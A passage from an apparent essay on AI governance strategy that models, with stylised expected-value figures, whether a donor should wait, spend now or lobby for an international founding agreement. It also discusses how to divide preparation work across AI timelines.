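With the original, proportional effects, her remaining 80 units are then worth 6.4 points in a founding, compared with 5 for holding all 100. Under drift, the plan is worth 2.31 points instead of 1.64, so it beats simply waiting in both cases. At a 40% chance of a founding, it also narrowly beats spending everything now, by 3.95 points to 3.8.

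This kind of preparation is hard to postpone, since nobody can train an experienced negotiator in a month. MacAskill and Taylor similarly argue that, in AI safety generally, putting off all the work for distant scenarios has drawbacks. People can also divide the work. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that those in key government jobs or at leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. An official who is already writing procurement rules should use her influence on them now.

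The donor could also try to make a founding more likely. Suppose the chance is 25%, and 30 units of lobbying would raise it to 45%. If access is guaranteed and effects are proportional to spending, lobbying and holding the other 70 units is worth 3.78 points. That is about the same as holding everything (3.73) and less than spending everything now (4.25).

But these figures count only what her own units add, and a founding might go better or worse than drift without her. If a founding made a good outcome 10 points more likely than drift would, raising the chance of a founding by 20 points would add another 2 points, which makes lobbying the best plan. If the strongest country wrote the text alone and made a good outcome 10 points less likely than drift would, the same lobbying would subtract 2 points. Having more influence at a founding is therefore not by itself a reason to want one, and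 she would need to judge whether it would go better than drift before she put any units into bringing it about.
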